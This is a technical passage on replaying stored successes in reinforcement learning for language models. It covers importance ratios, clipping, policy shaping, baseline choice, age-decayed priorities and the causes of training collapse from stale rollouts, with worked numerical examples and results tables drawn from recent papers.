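A replayed success differs from a fresh one in two ways, each with its own correction. The program deliberately selects it, so it appears more often than it would by chance, and an older policy generated it.

Suppose an older policy $\pi_b$ generated $N$ rollouts for a prompt, and the program draws rollout $i$ with probability $P(i)$. The fully corrected update is

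$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i)}{\pi_b(o_i)}\cdot r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is the whole output and $r_i$ its reward. The first factor is the draw weight that Schaul and colleagues used in prioritised replay. It undoes the preference for some rollouts over others. The second factor is the importance ratio, which undoes the change of policy.

To see what they do together, average over the draws first. The $P(i)$ cancels, which leaves the plain average over all $N$ rollouts. Then average over what the older policy could have written:

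$$\sum_o \pi_b(o)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(o)}{\pi_b(o)}\,r(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)=\sum_o\pi_\theta(o)\,r(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)$$

The right-hand side is the on-policy gradient. With both corrections in place, replay is exactly as slow on average as training without it.

For example, a buffer might hold 1,000 rollouts, one of them a success, and a program might draw that success half the time. If the model has changed since it generated the success and is now half as likely to write that solution, the importance ratio is 0.5.

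| Corrections applied | Average weight on the success per draw |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Importance ratio only | 0.25 |
| Draw weight only | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.0005 |

If the old rate was 1 in 1,000, the last figure is the rate at which the current model would write this solution itself. In the one-parameter model, reaching a 50% success rate would again take about 1,000 units of time instead of 8. Exact replay wouldn't amplify anything, but it would still make learning steadier, with a tiny push at every step instead of a large one after a long wait.

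Amplification is therefore a deliberate bias, and whoever sets up replay has to decide how much to accept. In this example, nearly all of the bias comes from leaving out the draw weight. Yoo and colleagues leave it out but keep a clipped importance ratio.

Deleting failures before they reach the buffer has the same effect as never drawing them. Mao and colleagues argue that an importance ratio can't correct for this, because the stored successes no longer follow the older policy's distribution, and they call the resulting bias potentially intractable. For a simple pass-or-fail filter, the bias is easy to fix by counting every generated rollout in $N$, including those the program threw away. With more complicated storage rules, $P(i)$ may be impossible to calculate.

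### Why the exact ratio fails on long outputs

The formula above uses the probability of a whole output, which is a product over its tokens. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% less likely. The ratio is then

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

so the stored success counts for about 1/23,000 of its original weight. At 100 tokens, the same drift would give a ratio of 0.37. At 4,000 tokens it gives about $10^{-17}$, and the success has in effect left the buffer.

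This downward drift is typical. For text that the older policy wrote, the average logarithm of the ratio is minus the KL divergence between the two policies, so it is never positive and falls further as the text gets longer. But the ratio itself always averages exactly 1, so if nearly all stored outputs have ratios close to zero, a very few must have enormous ones, and those would dominate the batch.

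GRPO's separate ratios for each token avoid these extremes but leave the mismatch in the preceding text uncorrected. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Seeds*, bound this error. Let $K_j$ be the average KL divergence between the two policies at token $j$. The distance between the contexts that the old and new policies reach at position $t$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_{j<t}K_j}$$

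on a scale from 0 (the same contexts) to 1 (no overlap). With a divergence of 0.001 per token, the limit is about 0.22 after 100 tokens and 0.71 after 1,000. The later parts of a long stored solution are therefore the least trustworthy as training data.

### What clipping does to a stored success

The effect of clipping on a positive example depends on whether the policy has made its tokens more or less likely. Suppose a token in a stored success had a probability of 0.5 when the model generated it, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If its probability has since risen to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3, which is above the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient.

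If the token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the ratio is 0.1. The clip is one-sided, so the lower limit of 0.8 doesn't apply. The ratio multiplies the gradient, so replay gives the token only a tenth of the gradient that plain imitation would, even though the model now rarely produces it.

Mao and colleagues fix half of this problem by splitting the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_b}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_b}$$

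Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the start of the current step. They clip only the first factor and use the second as a fixed weight, so clipping limits how far the policy moves in this step, regardless of how much it has changed since it generated the stored text.

The table gives the push on the token's own parameter for an advantage of 1, at the start of a step:

| Probability now (0.5 when written) | Ratio | Push with ordinary clipping | Push with the split ratio | Push with no ratio |
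|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The split ratio restores updates only for tokens that have become more likely. ARPO leaves out the ratio and treats the stored text as if the model had just written it, which gives the strongest updates to tokens that have become unlikely.

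Mao and colleagues compared all three on the number puzzle with the same replayed groups. Ordinary clipping slowed learning, and leaving out the ratio made performance collapse. These results may not apply to ARPO, because the replayed groups contained old failures as well as successes, while ARPO replays only successes and its failures are fresh. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that an uncorrected update can keep lowering a failure's log-probability without limit, but can raise a success's log-probability only to zero.

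### Policy shaping

Another way to help the unlikely tokens is to bend the ratio. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, replace it with

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+\beta},\qquad \beta=0.1$$

and leave out the clipping for these tokens. They developed this for solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which splits text into different tokens. Its token probabilities were therefore awkward to use, and they set them all to 1, so $x$ is simply the current model's probability for the token.

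The gradient multiplies the usual push by $x f'(x)=\beta x/(x+\beta)^2$:

| Current probability of the token | Push without shaping | Push with shaping | Push under plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Without shaping, training mostly reinforces tokens that the model already gives a fairly high probability. Shaping strengthens the update up to tenfold for tokens with a probability below about 22% and weakens it for the rest. For the rarest tokens, the update is still much weaker than it would be under imitation learning.

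Yan and colleagues added one outside solution to every seven fresh rollouts. A 7-billion-parameter maths model trained this way averaged 50.1% across six benchmarks, compared with 45.5% after ordinary training and 44.1% after plain imitation of the same solutions. Without shaping, the model learned quickly at first, but its entropy collapsed and it ended up performing about as well as with ordinary training. On a set of hard problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's reward fell to zero under ordinary training but improved steadily with the outside solutions.

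Yang, Bi and colleagues got a worse result when they ran the same method as a baseline. It averaged 46.3% on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, 2 points below ordinary training, and scored 5.2 points below it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used different training settings, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but the gain isn't guaranteed.

We can't infer much about a model's own stored successes from a stronger model's solution, because the stored successes contain far fewer surprising tokens. Their old probabilities are also available, so $x$ can be the true ratio. A token whose probability hasn't changed then has $x=1$ and gets 8% of the push that a fresh token would get. Shaping makes stored text count for much less overall, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy when Zhan and colleagues removed shaping from ExGRPO.

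### Training on successes alone

If the program replays only successes and leaves out the ratio, the update is weighted imitation: supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct outputs, with the advantage as the weight. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the whole range between this and the ordinary update by varying one number, the baseline $V$:

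$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_b}\big[(r(o)-V)\log\pi(o)\big]$$

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, only successes contribute to the update if the baseline is 0, and only failures contribute if it is 1. The choice of baseline affects only the noise in on-policy training, but with old data it also changes the final policy.

Their theorem gives the end point for a simple policy that can set the probability of each output freely. Suppose the older policy writes correct solution A 6% of the time, B 3% and C 1%, and otherwise fails, so its average reward is 0.1. If training on that fixed distribution continues until nothing changes, the formula gives:

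| Baseline | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (successes only) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.1 (the average reward) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three end points solve the problem every time. But using the group average as the baseline, as GRPO normally does, leaves only the most common solution, while training on successes alone keeps all three solutions in their original proportions. That difference could matter a great deal for a language model, which needs variety to cope with other problems.

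Arnal and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refreshing its training data only every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the group average, but training was stable when they lowered the baseline by 0.1 (rewards were 1 or −1).

When successes are rare, the shift can reinforce failures. In an all-fail group, every reward is −1 and the shift lowers the baseline to −1.1, so every failure gets an advantage of +0.1. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both explain that lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that imitates the older policy, including its mistakes. This term keeps the model from drifting, but in a run where most groups fail, it mostly makes the model imitate its own failures. Filtering out the all-fail groups first would avoid that.

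In a separate test, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that a lowered baseline averaged 48.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. The lowered baseline did worse than GRPO on AMC and both years of AIME, and better on the other four.

### Giving failures less weight

HPO, the method from Sana and colleagues, keeps the ordinary baseline and multiplies the negative advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. Their main test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in 5G networks, using fresh rollouts without a replay buffer:

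| Weight on negative advantages | Final reward | Average length of answers in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (successes only) | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
| Set automatically | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Trained on successes alone, the model stopped reasoning and guessed in 16 tokens. It still scored nearly as well as GRPO, which suggests that the task is fairly easy to guess. HPO also changes how the update accounts for length, but that change alone didn't help, as the row with a weight of 1 shows.

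The automatic version sets the weight to the number of positive advantages divided by the number of negative ones, with a minimum of 0.4. Sana and colleagues derive this by assuming that positive and negative terms have about the same average size. When successes are rare, the positive terms are larger on average, and the two sides of a group already balance before any reweighting. With one success in eight, the rule sets the weight to its minimum of 0.4, which makes the positive side 2.5 times as heavy as the negative side. The rule may work well because it favours successes rather than because it restores a balance.

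Most of the benefit comes early in training. On the harder version of a number puzzle, using a 3-billion-parameter model, the automatic version scored 0.54 after 200 steps while GRPO scored 0.40, but both scored 0.58 after 1,000 steps.

The collapse to 16 tokens probably doesn't mean that a buffer should hold failures too. Zhang and colleagues tried replaying failures alongside successes in RLEP and found no measurable improvement. They suggest that possible mistakes vary so widely that an old one has little to do with what the model gets wrong now. In RLEP, as in ExGRPO and ARPO, the fresh rollouts already supply failures for contrast. On this evidence, the safest combination is to replay only successes and keep learning from fresh failures at full or somewhat reduced weight.

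*ASymPO* (2026) gives another reason for caution about old failures. Without the generating policy as a common reference, the sizes of the positive and negative terms in the loss depend on how unlikely their outputs have become, so the terms no longer balance even when the advantages add up to zero.

### Fitting a target

All the updates so far tell the model which way to move, and leave it to clipping or a small learning rate to stop it from moving too far. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, specifies the destination instead. For a group of rollouts, let $p_i$ be the old policy's probability for output $i$ as a share of the group's total, and $u_i$ its GRPO advantage. The target share is

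$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{u_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{u_j}}$$

and the program trains the model to match it by minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i^\theta$, where $p_i^\theta$ is the current model's share. The gradient on each output's log-probability is $q_i-p_i^\theta$, which needs no importance ratio and no clipping.

Suppose one rollout in eight succeeds and the old policy assigned all eight the same probability. The success starts with 12.5% of the group's probability and has a target of 75%. The first update applies a push of 0.62, and the push shrinks to zero as the success's share approaches 75%, so repeating the same group many times can't keep raising its probability. If the success started out 100 times less likely than each failure, its target would be only about 3%, so very unlikely text still gets a low target.

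This built-in stopping point makes the method attractive for reusing data. In a toy task, a small network had to write eight binary tokens and earned a reward only if all were right. At the start, about 90% of groups contained no successes. Kaddour varied the number of passes over each batch from 1 to 16. The final error stayed below 2.3% with the target method, while GRPO's ranged from 1.1% to 37.6%.

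In language-model tests, the target method matched GRPO on grade-school maths. On a graph-colouring task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored close to zero for 300 steps with GRPO but reached about 0.96 with the target method. The gap was smaller for a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.81 with GRPO and 0.96 with the target method.

These results come from reusing a batch immediately after generating it. Kaddour warns that heavier reuse may still need off-policy corrections. He didn't test models above 1.7 billion parameters. The model also still learns nothing from a group of failed attempts alone, because the group's target equals its starting point.

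### Restarting from a stored prefix

The program can also use a stored success without training on old text. It keeps only the beginning, as context, and the current model writes a new ending. The ending needs no importance ratio because it is on-policy.

Yang, Bi and colleagues reuse a model's recent rollouts. Every eight steps, for example, the model writes complete rollouts for the next eight batches. The program trains on the first batch as usual. For each later batch, it cuts off the second half of every rollout, and the updated model continues from the cut. The program can train on the old first half too, using token ratios, or leave it out of the loss.

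| Model and task | Ordinary training | Restarts, training on the prefix too | Restarts, prefix left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 48.3% | 51.2% | not tested |
| 1.5B, maths | 53.8% | 54.5% | not tested |
| 4B, programming | 48.6% | 50.2% | 52.2% |

The programming result is the most interesting because leaving the old tokens out of the loss beat training on them by 2 points on otherwise identical data. But each configuration was run only once, so differences this small could be chance. The maths rows also show the best of several settings, although every setting tested with the 7-billion-parameter model beat ordinary training. Restarts made each step 10–20% slower.

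Cutting at a token where the model was uncertain, rather than at a fixed fraction, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 49.5%.

These prefixes came from failures as well as successes, and none was more than a few steps old. Applying the idea to rare successes is an extrapolation, but the toy example of credit assignment suggests that it could work. In that example, three decisive tokens each had a 10% chance of being right, so the success rate was 0.1%. If the program cuts a stored success just after the second decisive token, the model succeeds 10% of the time from there. Then 57% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, compared with 0.8% from the original prompt.

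However, these restarts teach the model only the third decisive token. From the original prompt, it would still get the first two right just 1% of the time. Once the model has learned the third, the program would have to move the cut back to just after the first decisive token, and later to the start. Each stage would begin with a success rate of about 10%, so a problem that needs 1,000 attempts would become three that need about 10 each. Yang, Bi and colleagues didn't test such a schedule, and the decisive tokens in a real solution aren't marked. To find the right cut, a program could try several and keep the earliest one from which the current model sometimes succeeds.

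## Keeping old outputs from destabilising training

The model keeps changing after it writes a success, so the text in a replay buffer gradually stops resembling what the model would write now. The model can still learn from this text for a while, but eventually training may slow down or collapse. Published age limits for old outputs range from three steps to more than a thousand updates, so copying one from a paper is risky.

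### How many old outputs still count

A few very large importance ratios can dominate a batch of old outputs. Effective sample size (ESS) measures how badly. For $n$ stored outputs with whole-output ratios $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight outputs with equal ratios have an effective sample size of 8. If one output has a ratio of 7 and the other seven each have a ratio of 1/7, the effective sample size drops to 1.3, so the batch is barely more useful than a single output.

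*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced FreshPER, proves an upper limit on this number, and there is a short way to derive it. The ratio averages 1 over outputs from the older policy $\pi_b$, so for large $n$ the effective sample size is about $n/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2]$. Since $\pi_b w=\pi_\theta$, the denominator is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2]=\sum_o\pi_b(o)\,w(o)^2=\sum_o\pi_\theta(o)\,w(o)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[w]$$

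The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[w]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[e^{\ln w}\big]\ \ge\ e^{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\ln w]}=e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_b)}$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{ESS}\le n\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_b)}$$

A thousand stored outputs are worth at most 135 fresh ones when the KL divergence is 2. The divergence adds up over the tokens of an output, so an average of 0.002 per token reaches 2 after 1,000 tokens.

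The true figure can be much lower than this limit. If $\ln w$ is normally distributed, the effective fraction of samples is $e^{-2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, or 1.8% at a divergence of 2.

The limit applies only to updates that use the exact ratio. Updates with token ratios, or with no ratio, can still learn from a stored success whose exact ratio is close to zero.

### What a collapse looks like

Much of the evidence on staleness comes from asynchronous training, where some GPUs generate rollouts while others update the model. The rollouts are several updates old by the time the model trains on them. These systems usually use each rollout once, so their results show the effect of age but not of repetition.

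Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with rollouts up to 10 updates old, using whole-output ratios capped at 8. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the KL divergence between the old and current policies rose sharply, and reward and accuracy fell sharply. The same sequence appeared with a smaller model on grade-school maths. On a number puzzle, the smaller model's accuracy fell almost to zero within about 50 steps.

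The usual fixes didn't work well. Reducing the learning rate tenfold made training more stable but slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy. A small penalty for moving away from the original model lowered the best accuracy and didn't prevent the collapse. Capping large ratios only delayed the collapse, and discarding outputs with large ratios sometimes removed nearly the whole batch.

Huang and colleagues instead adjust the learning rate $\eta$ at every step:

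$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{(\mathrm{ESS}/n)_{\text{now}}}{(\mathrm{ESS}/n)_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

The denominator is the ratio measured on fresh data. If the effective sample size falls to 13.5% of its normal value, the learning rate falls to 37% of its normal value. The method, VCPO, also chooses the baseline that makes the update least noisy. Training remained stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old. At a lag of 10 updates, the trained model scored 71.6% on a maths test after 93 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% after 134 GPU-hours when trained on fresh rollouts.

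### FreshPER: priorities that decay with age

A lower learning rate weakens the update from the whole batch, including the fresh outputs. FreshPER affects only the old ones, by drawing them less often. The priority of a stored episode with reward $r_i$ is

$$p_i=(|r_i|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\text{age}_i/\tau}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\tau$ sets the speed of the decay. The exponential comes from the limit on effective sample size. If the KL divergence grows by $1/\tau$ per step, the limit becomes $n\,e^{-\text{age}/\tau}$. This steady growth is a rough assumption, so $\tau$ needs tuning. At the default of 500, the priority halves about every 350 steps.

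Each step trains on one fresh batch and then two batches from the buffer, so the replay share is two-thirds. The tests covered eight environments, one of them at two levels of difficulty. Two of the eight were deliberately easy. The table shows the best score from each run on the others:

| Task | No replay | Prioritised replay, no decay | Prioritised replay with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine, 7B | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
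| AIME problems with up to three tries, 7B | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), easier, 0.5B | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, harder, 0.5B | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid), text, 0.5B | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images, 3B | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams, 3B | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

In every row, standard prioritised replay did worse than no replay, and replay with decay did better than both. The search result is the most convincing. Validation used 128 episodes, so the search scores correspond to 65 successes with no replay, 43 with standard prioritised replay and 95 with replay with decay. On the text version of FrozenLake, replay with decay succeeded in only one more episode than no replay.

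Percentage gains are misleading for Sokoban because its scores run from −1 to 3. The paper reports a 367% gain on the easier version, but the same improvement would be 121% if the scale were shifted to start at 0. On the harder version, the score rose, but dividing the gain by the negative starting score gives −39%. As shares of the full range, the two gains are 45% and 8%.

The best speed of decay varied with the task:

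| Decay constant τ | Sokoban, easier | FrozenLake, text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.30 | 0.266 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.336 |
| 1,500 | −0.90 | 0.328 |

The paper concludes that tasks where the policy changes faster need faster decay. The Sokoban results fit this, but on FrozenLake the results differ by at most nine episodes out of 128.

Replay did not help on the two easy tasks. In CliffWalking, which involves walking around a cliff on a grid, all three methods reached the best possible score. Training without replay reached it fastest, while the score with standard prioritised replay dipped to −17 during training. On grade-school maths, the model started above 93%, and all three methods ended near 97%.

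The decay alone seems unlikely to explain gains this large. On image-based FrozenLake, the score was 0.630 with decay and 0.250 without it, but the run lasted only 100 steps. FreshPER draws episodes in proportion to priority raised to the power 0.6, so by the end of that run the decay had lowered the oldest episode's relative chance of being drawn by only 11%, or by 30% if age counts each of the three batches per step separately.

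The version without decay also used Schaul and colleagues' weights to correct for uneven draws, while the default version with decay did not. Adding those weights to the decayed version on the text FrozenLake raised its best score only from 0.266 to 0.281, although it then kept that score until the end of the run. All the experiments used the same random seed. Old priorities probably harm training, but the size of the benefit from decay is uncertain.

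Prioritising episodes by the size of their reward may also matter. This favours successes when rewards are pass-or-fail, but in Sokoban a failure that scores −1 gets as much priority as an episode that scores +1, so an agent that mostly fails will mostly replay its failures.

For most of these tasks, the paper also capped the size of advantages at 0.2 instead of 20, because replay often diverged with the higher cap. The lower cap reduces the extra weight that rare successes usually get. In a group with one success in eight, it would change the advantages from +2.65 and −0.38 to +0.2 and −0.2, giving the success no more weight than each failure.

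### Very old outputs can still teach

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, tested a far more extreme case, training only on rollouts at least 256 updates old. With GRPO's usual clipping, training was stable but accuracy fell by 2.6 to 10.6 points across six models. Without clipping, the model learned much better at first, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but then collapsed. They conclude that stale data can be as informative as fresh data, and that the difficulty is using it safely.

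Clipping discards much of this information because it mostly affects unlikely tokens. If a token's probability starts at 0.9, it can rise to at most 1, a ratio of 1.11, so it never reaches the upper clipping limit of 1.2. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012. Among 90 million tokens from one stale run, those with ratios furthest from 1 had the highest entropy on average, so they were often points where the model was choosing between several continuations.

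Their method, M2PO, limits the average drift of the batch instead of the drift of each token. It computes

$$M_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ln\rho_i)^2$$

over the $N$ tokens that clipping could affect, and drops the most extreme token until $M_2$ is at most 0.04. That corresponds to a typical ratio of about 0.82 or 1.22, close to the usual clipping limits, but individual tokens can go well beyond it.

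Suppose 990 tokens in successful outputs have a log-ratio of 0.1 and another ten have a log-ratio of 2 (a ratio of 7.4). $M_2$ is then 0.050. Dropping three of the ten brings it below 0.04, so the model still learns from the other seven, whereas ordinary clipping would ignore all ten. On a 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO reduced the share of ignored tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%.

| Model | GRPO, nearly fresh data | GRPO, at least 256 updates old | M2PO, at least 256 updates old |
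|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

These are average accuracies on eight maths benchmarks, from the best checkpoint of each run. The runs on fresh data used ordinary clipping, so M2PO's small lead over them on most models doesn't mean that old data is better. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* reports a gain of 1.4 points over M2PO on one model, from a ratio that also accounts for the preceding text.

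### Which updates trigger the collapse

#### Failures that the policy has already abandoned

Tian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to 1,024 updates old, clipping the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was generated. The usual clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 limited accuracy, while a wider interval of 0 to 5 gave strong early gains followed by a collapse. They traced the collapse to tokens in old failed rollouts. With a lower limit of 0, training can keep making these tokens less likely. Their average ratio dropped sharply before the collapse, whereas in stable runs it stayed close to 1.

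They then looked for tokens in failed outputs whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001, and removed different parts of those outputs from the update:

| Removed from the update | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only the tokens with tiny ratios | Collapse |
| The other tokens after the first tiny ratio | Stable |
| Everything after the first tiny ratio | Stable |
| The whole output | Stable |

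The harm comes mainly from the text that follows the abandoned token. Suppose a failed solution opens with a token that the model once chose 10% of the time and now chooses once in a million. That token has a ratio of 0.00001, so its update is tiny. The later tokens may still be likely given that opening, with ratios near 1, so GRPO keeps lowering their probabilities at full strength. The exact whole-output ratio would have reduced these updates to almost nothing, because the model now hardly ever reaches that text.

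The method, μ-GRPO, drops a failed output entirely once any of its tokens falls below the threshold. This removed only 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average. Using data up to 1,024 updates old, μ-GRPO matched or slightly beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and was 2.1 points worse on the fifth. Training took 17% to 56% less time. Occasionally generating new rollouts still helped. Over 4,096 updates, accuracy was 48.0% with four rounds of generation and 45.7% with one.

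#### Too many negative tokens

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO* (unrelated to the BAPO of Wan and colleagues), blame a wider imbalance. They found that tokens from failures outnumbered those from successes and contributed more to the loss. One reason is that the model writes longer outputs on hard problems, so failures contain more tokens and count for more when the loss weights every token equally.

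Older data also made entropy fall faster. Xi and colleagues derive an approximate rule for its change in one update:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln\pi_\theta(o_t),\,A_tX_t\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_t$ is the advantage of token $o_t$, and $X_t$ is 0 if clipping removes the token and 1 otherwise. Entropy falls when the update raises the probability of likely tokens or lowers that of unlikely ones. It rises when the update raises the probability of unlikely tokens, but the upper clipping limit tends to remove those tokens.

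In a preliminary test, raising the upper limit improved performance and increased entropy. Loosening the lower limit worsened performance and made entropy fall faster, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding about old failures. The full method adjusts both limits for every batch until tokens from successes supply a chosen share of the loss. It outperformed fixed limits at every level of staleness tested.

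#### Large gradients from unlikely tokens

A token pushes the weights more when it is less likely, as in the toy example of credit assignment, where the push was $1-\pi$. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that these large pushes interfere with likely tokens. Training is meant to make tokens from successful outputs more likely, but after one training step, this had happened for slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 0.75.

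One remedy gives unlikely tokens a smaller advantage, and another updates them separately from the other tokens. These methods improved results on logic puzzles by up to 46%. But in a rare success, the unlikely tokens may be the ones that led to the solution, in which case shrinking their updates also weakens what the model learns from replay.

Leaving old failures out of the buffer is the safer first step. A stored success never gets a negative advantage from its group's average, and a buffer that holds only successes can't contain the abandoned failures that caused the collapse in Tian and colleagues' runs. This may be one reason why ExGRPO trained well without an age limit. However, a few successes with huge whole-output ratios could still destabilise training by dominating a batch.

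### How learning rate and delay combine

The number of updates since a rollout was generated doesn't show how far the policy has moved, because that also depends on the size of each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both. The software that generated the rollouts received new weights every $S$ updates, and the learning rate $\eta$ stayed constant during each run. The table shows how many updates two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, completed before collapsing. Both gave identical results:

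| Updates between new weights (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Two patterns fit these results. The first is that $S\eta$ predicts whether a run collapses. Every run with $S\eta$ at or below $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at or above $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. Doubling the delay $S$ therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate $\eta$ to keep training stable.

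The second predicts when. For the runs that collapsed,

$$t_{\text{collapse}}\times\eta=3.2\times10^{-5}$$

whatever the delay. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a constant twice as large.

A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. At $S=32$, reducing the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the run was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Distinguishing a delayed collapse from a prevented one requires a test that runs longer than the expected collapse time.

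These numbers are so exact partly because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the generator received new weights. At $S=32$, the recorded times are therefore multiples of 32. Most settings had only one run, although repeating the runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at $S=32$ with three seeds gave the same times.

The constants don't carry over to other training setups. Tian and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and new rollouts every four updates. $S\eta$ was therefore $4\times10^{-6}$, so training should have collapsed at around update 32, yet their ordinary GRPO run reached its normal accuracy over 4,096 updates. It makes sense to find the boundary with a few short runs on your own setup, then test the chosen setting for as long as the real run will last.

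### Why the published age limits disagree

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly at first when it trained on rollouts up to eight updates old.

| Study | Age of the outputs | Treatment of old outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | up to 3 steps | mixed with fresh groups | better than GRPO |
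| Li, Ling and colleagues | up to 8 updates | no filtering | slower early learning |
| Yoo and colleagues | up to 10 or 60 steps | clipped token ratios | 10 helped, 60 hurt |
| Huang and colleagues | up to 10 updates | capped whole-output ratios | collapse |
| FreshPER | up to 400 steps | priority falls with age | better than no replay |
| Zheng and colleagues | at least 256 updates | drops extreme tokens | close to fresh data or better |
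| Tian and colleagues | up to 1,024 updates | drops abandoned failures | close to fresh data |

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different units. Zheng and colleagues make four updates per step, so 256 updates are 64 steps, close to the longest limit Yoo and colleagues tried. The two groups also measured different things. Yoo and colleagues' 60-step limit lowered accuracy slightly but didn't cause a collapse.

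Learning rate explains differences within one setup but not the largest gap in the table. Huang et al. and Tian et al. both used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, yet one group's training collapsed at 10 updates and the other's succeeded at 1,024.

Batch size doesn't explain that gap either. The run that collapsed at 10 updates used 512 rollouts per batch, twice as many as Tian and colleagues used. In a separate test on a fixed set of rollouts, Tian and colleagues got higher accuracy with small batches than with large ones (44.2% against 41.9%), even though small batches meant many more updates on ageing data. Small batches may still make training less stable when whole-output ratios are already noisy.

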